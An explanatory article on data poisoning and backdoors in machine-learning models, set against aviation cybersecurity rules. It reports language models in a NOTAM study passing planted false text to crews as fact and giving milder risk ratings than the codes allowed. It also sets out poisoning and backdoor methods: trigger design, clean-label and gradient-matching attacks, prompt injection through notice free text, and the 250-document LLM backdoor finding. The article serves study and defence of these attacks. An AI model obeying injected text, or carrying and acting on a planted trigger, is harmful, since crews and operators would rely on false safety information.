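# Data poisoning of machine-learning systems and how aviation-style cybersecurity rules address it

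## What data poisoning is and how it differs from attacks on a running model

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning model learns from in order to change how the finished model behaves. The attacker does not have to break into the developer's computers or tamper with the model itself. For example, if a spam filter keeps learning from its users' mail, spammers can send those users enough misleading messages to train the filter to let spam through.

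Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as voluntary guidance, numbered AI 100-2, and the current edition dates from March 2025. It lists a few cases from outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to spoil the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Someone also uploaded many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, causing it to misclassify that family. All of these systems kept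 updating themselves on material from outsiders. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult where a developer controls the training more tightly, but they add that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that many developers use.

Civil aviation is now working out how to approve systems that contain such models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for machine-learning applications. Its worked examples include a camera system that guides a landing and software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. A corrupted model in systems like these could endanger people on board.

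### Training, test data and parameters

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces an output, such as "runway" or "no runway". A very simple model has one or two parameters, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions.

The developer collects *training data*, usually inputs paired with the right answers, or *labels*. A training program then searches for the parameter values that give the smallest total error on those examples. The measure of error is called the *loss*. Before training, the developer also sets aside some examples as *test data*, which the training program does not use. If the finished model does well on them, it has probably learned a general pattern instead of memorising the training examples.

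A good test result covers only the kinds of input in the test data. A model can score well on those and still fail badly on an input that nobody thought to include.

Most developers freeze the model's parameters after testing and then deploy the model, which EASA calls offline learning. In online learning, the parameters keep changing with data from operation, so an attacker can try to poison them for as long as the system runs.

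### Poisoning and evasion as formulas

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a developer. The developer starts with a set D of n clean examples. The attacker, who may know all of D and the developer's method, adds a set P of poisoned examples whose size is at most a fraction ε of n. The developer then trains in the usual way on everything:

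θ(P) = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over all examples (x, y) in D ∪ P

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its label and ℓ for the loss on one example. The attacker's problem is to

choose P, with |P| ≤ εn, so as to maximise A(θ(P))

where A is some measure of harm. The attacker controls P alone, and the developer's own training program turns P into bad parameters. A therefore has to measure the finished model. A strange-looking example that leaves the parameters where they were has achieved nothing.

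In one variant of data poisoning, the attacker alters existing training examples instead of adding new ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) uses this variant for attacks on image classifiers. The attacker modifies a fraction of the training images, usually under 1%, changing no pixel by more than a small fixed amount and leaving the labels as they were. The result is a *clean-label poison*, an example whose label looks correct to a human reviewer. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) argues that adding examples is the more realistic threat, because altering them normally requires breaching the developer's database, while anyone can put new material where a developer will later collect it. Alteration is more plausible when the attacker owns the data. For example, people who do not want a company to train on their pictures can slightly alter them before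 publication so that a model learns little from them.

An *evasion attack* leaves training alone. The parameters θ are fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change δ to a single input:

find δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, such that f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y

The function f is the model, y is the correct answer for x, and r limits the size of the change, often so that a person would not notice it. Such an attack breaks what EASA's glossary calls *stability*, which means that a small change to the input produces only a small change in the output. Stability offers little protection against poisoning, because a stable model can give the same wrong answer for an input and for small variations of it.

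### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a model must sort numbers into class A and class B. The training data contain 100 examples of each class, with an average of 2 for class A and 8 for class B. Training computes these two averages, which are the model's only parameters. The model then assigns each new number to the class whose average is nearer, so the boundary between the classes is halfway between the averages, at 5.

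An attacker now adds ten points at 20 and labels them A. The new average of class A is (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110, or 3.64, and the boundary moves to (3.64 + 8) / 2, or 5.82. Inputs between 5 and 5.82, such as 5.5, used to fall in class B and now fall in class A. The training program ran correctly on the data it was given. The attacker added ten points to 200 clean ones, so ε is 5%.

A developer who plotted the data would immediately spot ten points at 20. Suppose the developer therefore discards any point more than 5 units from the true average of its class. The attacker can then place class A points no higher than 7, and needs 26 of them to push the boundary past 5.5. Without the filter, six points at 20 would have been enough. Filtering makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

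A real developer also does not know the true class averages. Steinhardt and colleagues tested this kind of filter on images of handwritten ones and sevens, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the filter used the true averages, none of the attacks they considered pushed the error above 4%. When it estimated them from the poisoned data, an attack drove the error to 40%, because the poison had shifted the averages the filter relied on.

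### Three aims of poisoning

The harm A in the formula can be error on any inputs the attacker chooses. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) uses this setup and assumes that the attacker knows the test set in advance but the developer does not. The choice of inputs gives the three categories that Cinà, Grosse and colleagues use in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), their survey of more than 100 papers.

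An attacker who wants to increase a model's errors across all ordinary inputs is aiming for *general degradation*, also called indiscriminate or availability poisoning. It works like a denial of service, since a bad enough model is useless. The amount of poison needed varies enormously with the data. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. Reviews have thousands of possible words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which makes poison easier to hide. General degradation is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice because it lowers the accuracy figures that every developer checks.

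*Targeted poisoning* aims to make a model err on one or a few chosen inputs. An attacker might want a fake-news filter to pass everything from a single website. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the attack doesn't show up in the usual figures. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, as when a small patch on an image makes a classifier report the wrong object. One can arise in the two-class example if every point also has a second measurement, which is zero in all honest data, and the model compares straight-line distances to the two class averages. The attacker adds ten points labelled A, each with a first measurement of 8, which is typical of class B, and a second measurement of 20, which serves as the trigger. The average of class A moves to 2.55 on the first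 measurement and 1.82 on the second. For ordinary inputs, the boundary on the first measurement is now 4.97, almost exactly where it was. For inputs with a second measurement of 20, the boundary is 11.6, so the model classifies an otherwise typical member of class B as class A. Testing on honest data would never reveal the backdoor, because none of that data contains the trigger.

A backdoor requires the attacker to influence not only the training data but also a later input, because someone has to put the trigger into an input when the model is in use.

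### Attacks on a running model

Evasion is one of several attacks that people confuse with poisoning. In an *oracle attack*, an attacker queries a model repeatedly to learn how it works or what it was trained on. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a language model reads while in use. An intruder can also tamper directly with the files that hold a model's parameters. The table compares these attacks on the points that matter most to defenders.

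| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | A way to add or alter some training examples; for a backdoor, also a way to place the trigger | In every copy of the model, until someone repairs or replaces it | Find the poison, remove it and retrain |
| Evasion | During use | Control over an input; knowledge of the model helps | For that input, or while the altered object is in view | Reject the input; train a more robust model |
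| Oracle attack | During use | Permission to send queries and read the answers | The model does not change, but leaked information stays leaked | Limit queries; retrain with privacy protection |
| Prompt injection | During use | A way to place text where the model will read it | While the text remains in the model's input | Delete the text; restrict what it can influence |
| Tampering with model files | Usually after training | Permission to write to the files, or a place in the supply chain | Until someone replaces the files | Restore a verified copy |

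The clean two-class model has its boundary at 5. An evasion attacker changes an input from 5.5 to 4.9, which changes the class of that input and no other. An oracle attacker sends the input 5, then 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries locate a boundary between 0 and 10 to within 0.01. An intruder with access to the file overwrites the average 2 with 3.64.

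That intruder ends up with the same model that the poisoner's ten points produced, but the two attacks call for different defences. If the developer recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the file at the end of training, the overwritten file will no longer match it. The poisoned model will pass this check because its file is the one the training program wrote. The evidence of poisoning is in the training data and their *provenance*, the record of where the data came from and what was done to them.

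Sources define these categories differently. NIST's taxonomy lists tampering with a model's parameters as "model poisoning", separate from data poisoning, while EASA's glossary uses "poisoning" for changes to either the data or the model. One attack can also prepare for another. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers often extract a model through queries as a step toward another attack, since they can use a working copy to prepare evasion attacks at leisure. EASA notes that an oracle attack may also prepare for poisoning.

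Attackers have used evasion in practice for longer than other attacks on machine learning, often with crude methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, and used none of the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. Defending against evasion is harder than carrying it out. Training on altered inputs makes a model more robust, but it takes more computing time and usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs.

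Poisoning causes the developer the most trouble after it is discovered. Deleting the bad examples does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the developer must work out which examples were bad and then retrain the model or try to patch its parameters.

### Planted text in notices to pilots

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing in one stream of text, and does not reliably keep them apart. In aviation, an attacker could try this through a notice to pilots, or NOTAM, which announces things like a closed runway or a broken landing aid. Each notice has a coded line that gives the subject and condition, and a free-text field that repeats and expands on the codes. Software vendors are building language models into tools that brief crews from these notices.

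Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, tested what happens when an attacker can write in the free text of a notice but leaves the codes intact. The notice stays formally valid, and existing controls check its format and sender but not what the text means. In the more realistic half of the study, Brooker added 24 different pieces of false text, written in the clipped style of genuine notices, to real notices from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Seven models then rated the airport's safety as green, yellow or red.

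All seven models passed some of the false text on to the reader as fact, in 6% to 40% of attacked cases, and none did so on 60 clean notices. All seven also gave some ratings milder than the codes allowed. In one case, the codes marked a runway at Atlanta as closed, but the planted text said the closure was over. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the contradiction and advised the crew to check, but still rated the airport green.

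The result depends partly on what counts as a failure. In an earlier round with invented notices, two professional pilots labelled the same outputs without knowing which came from attacks. One judged 80% of the attacked outputs compromised and the other 25%. They disagreed mainly about answers that gave the correct risk level but also told the crew about a nonexistent exemption. The stricter pilot has the better case, because a crew could act on the false exemption even when the risk level is correct.

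This attack differs from poisoning in its defence, which required no retraining. Brooker added a rule to the models' standing instructions that free text can never override the codes. On false text written after the rule was fixed, none of the five commercial models gave a mild rating or passed on any planted content. Two models with openly available parameters still failed in some cases. For them, a simple program outside the model that reads the codes and sets a minimum severity closed most of the gap in the ratings. A text filter was less helpful. When it missed an attack and reported that it had found no conflict, six of the seven models raised fewer warnings than they had without the filter.

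The rule also caused false alarms, with two of the commercial models flagging 18% and 57% of clean notices. The test was small, with one run of 40 scenarios per condition, and Brooker wrote both the attacks and the defences. An attacker who adapts to the rule might do better. An attacker who can forge the codes along with the text would also do better, because the notice would contain no contradiction to find.

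This remedy would not work against a poisoned model. If an attacker had trained a backdoor into the briefing model, an innocuous phrase in a truthful notice could trigger it. The notice's codes and text would agree, and the fault would be in the model's parameters. The external check on severity would still catch a rating that was too mild, because it does not depend on the model.

### Safety, security and the ladder of aviation rules

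Aviation regulators have traditionally separated safety, which deals with failures and honest mistakes, from security, which deals with people who intend harm. EASA defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability of network and information systems. Safety engineers estimate how often a sensor will wear out or a designer will overlook a condition, and how bad the consequences would be. Such failure rates are of little use in security, because an attacker chooses when to act and tries again after failing. Data poisoning belongs to both fields because it is deliberate and may make an aircraft unsafe.

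EASA certifies aircraft designs in the European Union and drafts the safety rules, and the European Commission adopts the binding ones. The FAA, its US counterpart, writes its own regulations, certifies aircraft and, unlike EASA, runs the country's air traffic control. A manufacturer needs approval from both agencies to sell an aircraft in both markets.

European rules form a ladder, and the force of a text depends on its rung:

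- A *regulation* is binding law. At the top is the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, with more detailed implementing rules beneath it.
- A *certification specification* is a set of technical requirements that EASA publishes for a type of product, such as large aeroplanes. It binds nobody by itself, but once EASA makes it part of the certification basis for a particular design, the manufacturer has to meet it.
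- An *acceptable means of compliance* (AMC) is a non-binding method that EASA accepts as showing that a rule is met. A company may use another method if it can show that the result is as good.
- An *industry standard* holds the engineering detail. Committees of manufacturers and regulators write these standards in bodies such as EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA and SAE in the United States, and a standard gains official weight when an AMC refers to it.

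EASA's concept paper on machine learning is outside this hierarchy of rules. EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance and intends it to prepare for formal rules, but may invoke it in an individual certification project. The American hierarchy differs at the second level, where the FAA's technical requirements for large aeroplanes are themselves federal regulations. The FAA's *advisory circulars* serve roughly the same purpose as an AMC.

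## Hidden triggers in image-recognition models

Most of the machine learning now proposed for aircraft is computer vision, including the landing camera and the X-ray inspection software in EASA's examples. Research on backdoors in such models began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a neural network, the layered kind of model used in modern image recognition, or who downloads one already trained. The customer tests the model on private images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest supplier therefore needs a model that passes this test and still contains a backdoor.

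### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a small picture onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training data. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. They trained a separate model for each of these triggers.

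A model without a backdoor classified 90.0% of ordinary test signs correctly. The models with the yellow square, bomb and flower backdoors scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. They misread 90%, 94% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, a measure called the attack success rate. However, the bomb model recognised only 76% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88% for the model without a backdoor, so a developer who could compare the two class by class might have become suspicious.

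The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence that a trigger works in the physical world, and later researchers found that physical triggers are harder to get working than this result suggests.

The last experiment concerned *fine-tuning*, in which a developer adapts a trained network to a new task instead of starting again. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on American signs, kept the early layers that extract shapes and colours, and retrained the later layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model built the same way from an American one without a backdoor. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. When the signs carried the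 trigger, the new model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the comparison model's fell only to 70.2%.

The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 25%, which matches a strengthened version of the attack. In that version, the researchers found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20, which also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%. An attacker who can only contribute training data could not do this, because it requires editing the model's parameters directly.

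### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

As in the two-class example, ordinary test data do not contain the trigger, so a larger test set of the same kind would not help. A tester could paste triggers onto the test images, but would first have to guess what the attacker chose. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger.

The digit experiment also shows why a backdoor reduces accuracy so little. Some of the filters in the network's first layer appeared to detect only the trigger, leaving the others to recognize digits. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned model's.

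Much simpler models have the same weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) includes tests on small images of digits and clothing. The trigger worked on every digit at all three levels of poisoning against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the clothing images, ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. That drop was for a linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned, and the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Wrong labels without a trigger, by contrast, visibly reduced ordinary performance.

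### Clean-label poisoning

Anyone who looks through the BadNets training data can find stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses no mislabelled images. The attack targets a single image, which the attacker selects in advance and never alters.

The attack exploits the way a network processes an image. The earlier layers convert the pixels into a list of numbers called *features*, and the last layer draws the boundaries between classes using only those features. Two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

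Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain photograph of an airplane, t, a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, b, and looks for a poisoned image p:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of image x. The first term pulls the features of the poison image towards those of the airplane. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the frog picture, and β sets their balance. A human reviewer sees a frog and correctly labels the image "frog". During training, the model has to put this image on the frog side of the boundary, and the airplane, which has almost the same features, may end up there too.

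How well this works depends on how much of the network the developer retrains. Shafahi and colleagues first took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. Adding one poisoned image to about 1,800 clean ones was enough for the attack to succeed. It worked on all 1,099 targets they tried, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that the task was unusually favourable to the attack. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example perfectly, including the poisoned one.

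Retraining the whole network defeated the single poisoned image, because the early layers could then change and learned to tell the poisoned frog from the airplane. The network's features again placed the poison with the frogs, away from the target. To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poisons made from different pictures and overlaid a copy of the target on each at 30% opacity. About 60% of attacks then succeeded in a test with birds and dogs. The overlay is often hard to notice in the tiny images of CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection they used, but it would be easier to see in a large photograph.

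Both versions require the attacker to know the network's parameters. This is plausible when a developer starts from a popular network that anyone can download.

### The dispute over test conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argued that results like these depended heavily on how researchers set up their tests. They reproduced four clean-label attacks under roughly the original conditions, then changed the conditions one at a time. Two were targeted attacks: feature collision (the Poison Frogs method) and convex polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The other two planted backdoors while keeping the trigger inconspicuous in the training images.

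Neither of the targeted attacks had been tested with *data augmentation*, the routine practice of randomly cropping and flipping images during training. With augmentation and a standard training method, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Three of the attacks dropped below 20% when the victim's network had a different architecture, or arrangement of layers, from the one the attacker had used to prepare the poison. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were also visibly distorted.

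The researchers then set up a common benchmark in which an attacker could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original conditions | Fine-tuning, network known | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
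| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

These figures are not evidence against BadNets, because there the attacker also controls the labels. One clean-label attack, bullseye polytope, did well when the developer fine-tuned a network the attacker knew. This newer relative of convex polytope reached 85% in that case, but only 8.5% when the attacker did not know the network.

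Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, answered with an attack designed for networks trained from scratch. Training proceeds in small steps, and the *gradient* of the loss determines the direction of each step. If the attacker could insert the target image with the wrong label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the desired mistake. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way, by minimising

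1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient from the mislabelled target, g_poison is the summed gradient from the poisoned images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The developer's own training then moves the model towards the mistake.

The attack can also succeed despite augmentation. When the developer used augmentation, 33% of attacks succeeded if the attacker had ignored it, compared with 91% if the attacker had simulated cropping and flipping while preparing the poison. On the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 26% success for networks trained from scratch, about ten times the best figure in the table. Geiping and colleagues raised their result from 30% to 41% by preparing the poison on several architectures, including the victim's.

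*Witches' Brew* also works on a much larger scale. *MetaPoison* (2020) had already shown clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch, but Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would take over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet. *Witches' Brew* took under four hours. By altering 0.05% of the images, they made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80% of the time, provided they knew its architecture. They also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. It ranked the wrong answer first in one run out of five, even with much larger pixel changes.

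*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) applied gradient matching to backdoors. The trigger is a small coloured patch that never appears in the training data. Altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 images gave the attack an 85% success rate, and accuracy on ordinary images was 92.2%, against 92.3% for a clean model. Two older hidden-trigger methods succeeded about 4% of the time under comparable conditions. These tests allowed pixel changes of 16 levels, twice the benchmark's limit, and at 8 levels *Sleeper Agent*'s success rate fell to 37%. The rate averaged 30% when the attacker prepared the poison on one network and the victim used another architecture, and was 54% when the attacker used a mixture of architectures other than the victim's. Souri and colleagues warn that results varied widely, with some attacks succeeding on almost every image and others on few.

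Newer attacks succeed fairly often despite augmentation and a secret architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues were right about the early methods, but their objection no longer justifies relying on either defense.

Researchers have since questioned what an average success rate means. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran the *Witches' Brew* attack on 100 airplane images, trying to make a model misclassify each one as every other class in turn. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time in 59% of cases and less than 40% of the time in 17%. Success depended largely on how consistently a clean model had classified the image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the airplanes it got right most consistently and 94% of the time on those it got right least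 consistently.

A developer could use this measure to find vulnerable images before any attack. The model's final confidence is a poor substitute. In one comparison, two groups of airplane images both had average confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. The measure failed on a harder collection with 200 classes, perhaps because the model had not learned those classes well.

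Xu and colleagues want researchers to report results on the hardest targets, which gives a cautious estimate of an attack's power. A safety engineer should care at least as much about the easiest targets, since an attacker with several acceptable targets would choose an easy one.

### Object detectors and physical triggers

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image. An *object detector* draws a box around each object it finds and names the object, which makes it more useful for a camera on a vehicle. *BadDet* (2022) introduced four backdoor attacks on detectors. Depending on the attack, the trigger makes a nonexistent object appear, changes the class of one object, changes the class of everything in view, or makes an object disappear from the results.

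In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies had overstated the success of such attacks. A detector may draw two boxes around one object, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class. Earlier studies counted this as a success, although the system would still have received the correct class. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the original *BadDet* attack made three detectors report the wrong class for over 99% of triggered objects, but the detectors also reported the true class for 45% to 76% of these objects.

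Hiding objects from detectors by poisoning alone was even less reliable. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on road-sign images with a blue square as the trigger, then tested them on photographs of real signs carrying a real blue square. One attack hid 70% of the signs from one type of detector but less than 1% from another. Adding more poisoned data either did not help or badly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

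Their own attack adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently recognises the true class of an object with the trigger. It hid between 60% and 85% of the real signs, depending on the detector. The attacker has to control the training program as well as the data, so the threat comes from a dishonest contractor or the publisher of a ready-made model, not from someone who can only add images to a dataset.

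Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. But on two of the four detectors, the original *BadDet* attack changed the class of about 80% of the real signs, and the true class remained visible for only about 22%. A developer would not know in advance whether a particular detector would resist the attack.

Changing a detector's training labels can also expose the attacker, because a reviewer may notice that an image contains more objects than its label file lists. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes an attack that avoids this by leaving the labels unchanged and placing triggers in the background, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, the attack hid only 32% to 38% of objects when the trigger's size differed between training and testing. Varying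 the size during training raised this to between 55% and 80%.

Size, position and viewing angle matter because a trigger looks different through a real camera than in an edited training image. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on detector backdoors as still at an early stage and credits the first physical attack to researchers who used a T-shirt as the trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug, shown in the training images from several angles, at many sizes and in many places. The resulting backdoor reportedly works at varying camera distances. An everyday object also attracts less attention than a coloured square, in the training data and at the scene.

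Ready-made models remain a risk after fine-tuning. *BadDet* found that training on a different, clean dataset did not remove its backdoors. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean road-sign images, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40% of objects. A developer with thousands of clean images might do better, but a manufacturer that downloads a detector and briefly adapts it to its own images should not assume that this has removed any backdoor.

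### Aerial, drone and runway images

Researchers have published backdoor tests on images taken from above. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, illustrates the attack on a collection of land-use images and describes a version by Dräger and colleagues that makes the poison invisible to a reviewer. These models sort finished images into categories and do not guide an aircraft. The survey also describes a backdoor that reduced the performance of a multi-drone system by about 50%, but that attack targeted the policy for distributing computing work, not image recognition.

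No published study appears to have tested data poisoning on a runway detector, and research on such detectors is limited. According to *LARD* (2023), a public dataset of runway images, only private aviation companies were then working on deep learning with a forward-facing aircraft camera. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among the main difficulties in the field, along with the changing apparent size of the runway. That change in size would also make an attack harder, because the trigger would have to work over much of the approach. The road-sign results suggest that this is possible.

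## 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training text

The image experiments measured an attacker's effort as a share of the training data, such as 1% of CIFAR-10, and earlier studies of language models mostly did the same. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. About 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model they tested. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

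Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web, to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). In *post-training*, the developer turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A company that buys the model may then fine-tune it on its own documents. Anyone who publishes web pages has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data, but tampering with the data used in later stages usually requires access to a supplier or contractor.

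### Design of the experiment

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

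The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a made-up keyword appeared. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the keyword and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, which gave 72 models.

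They measured success by *perplexity*, which indicates how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the keyword and once without. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

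The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Graphs published by Anthropic show that the final increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. All four models picked up the backdoor at about the same point in training, when they had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

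Larger models learn from fewer examples but are also trained on more clean text, and these two effects might cancel out. The runs with half and double the text suggest that the amount of clean text matters little by itself, at least for the two smaller sizes.

### What a percentage hides

The average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text (420,000 / 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's (420,000 / 12 billion), a share about 22 times as large. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the text, a share that earlier studies often assumed.

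| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Assuming that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data makes large models look safer, because few attackers could place the 155,000 documents this would take for the largest model. But the attack took only 250 documents in every row of the table. A percentage is just as misleading when used as a limit on unvetted text. A developer who let unvetted text make up 0.001% of the largest model's training set would admit about 1,500 documents, six times as many as the attack required. A larger training set also gives an attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

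Measuring poison as a percentage of the training text probably still makes sense for attacks that degrade a model generally. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted random parts of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants that change with model size and training time. To cause general degradation, an attacker has to outweigh the clean text that teaches the same predictions. Clean text does little to counteract a backdoor, because it almost never contains the trigger.

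### Changing the mix, the behaviour and the training stage

Pretraining 72 models was expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers had published copies saved throughout pretraining. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack again had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

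The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples overall when each training batch contained more of them. Training adjusts the model's parameters once per batch, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. When they used batches made entirely of poison, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, whether they started early or late in pretraining. So the number needed is not always 250, even for simple behaviours.

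They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the result. The curve they fitted to these runs was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit about as well, so it is only a description of their data.

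GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, took more poisoned examples to backdoor. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 of them, at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than dataset size. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

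### More harmful behaviour takes more poison

Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour and an easy one to teach a model. Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and leaves open whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that many more poisoned documents are needed when the target is an *agent*, a language model that can run commands or use other software.

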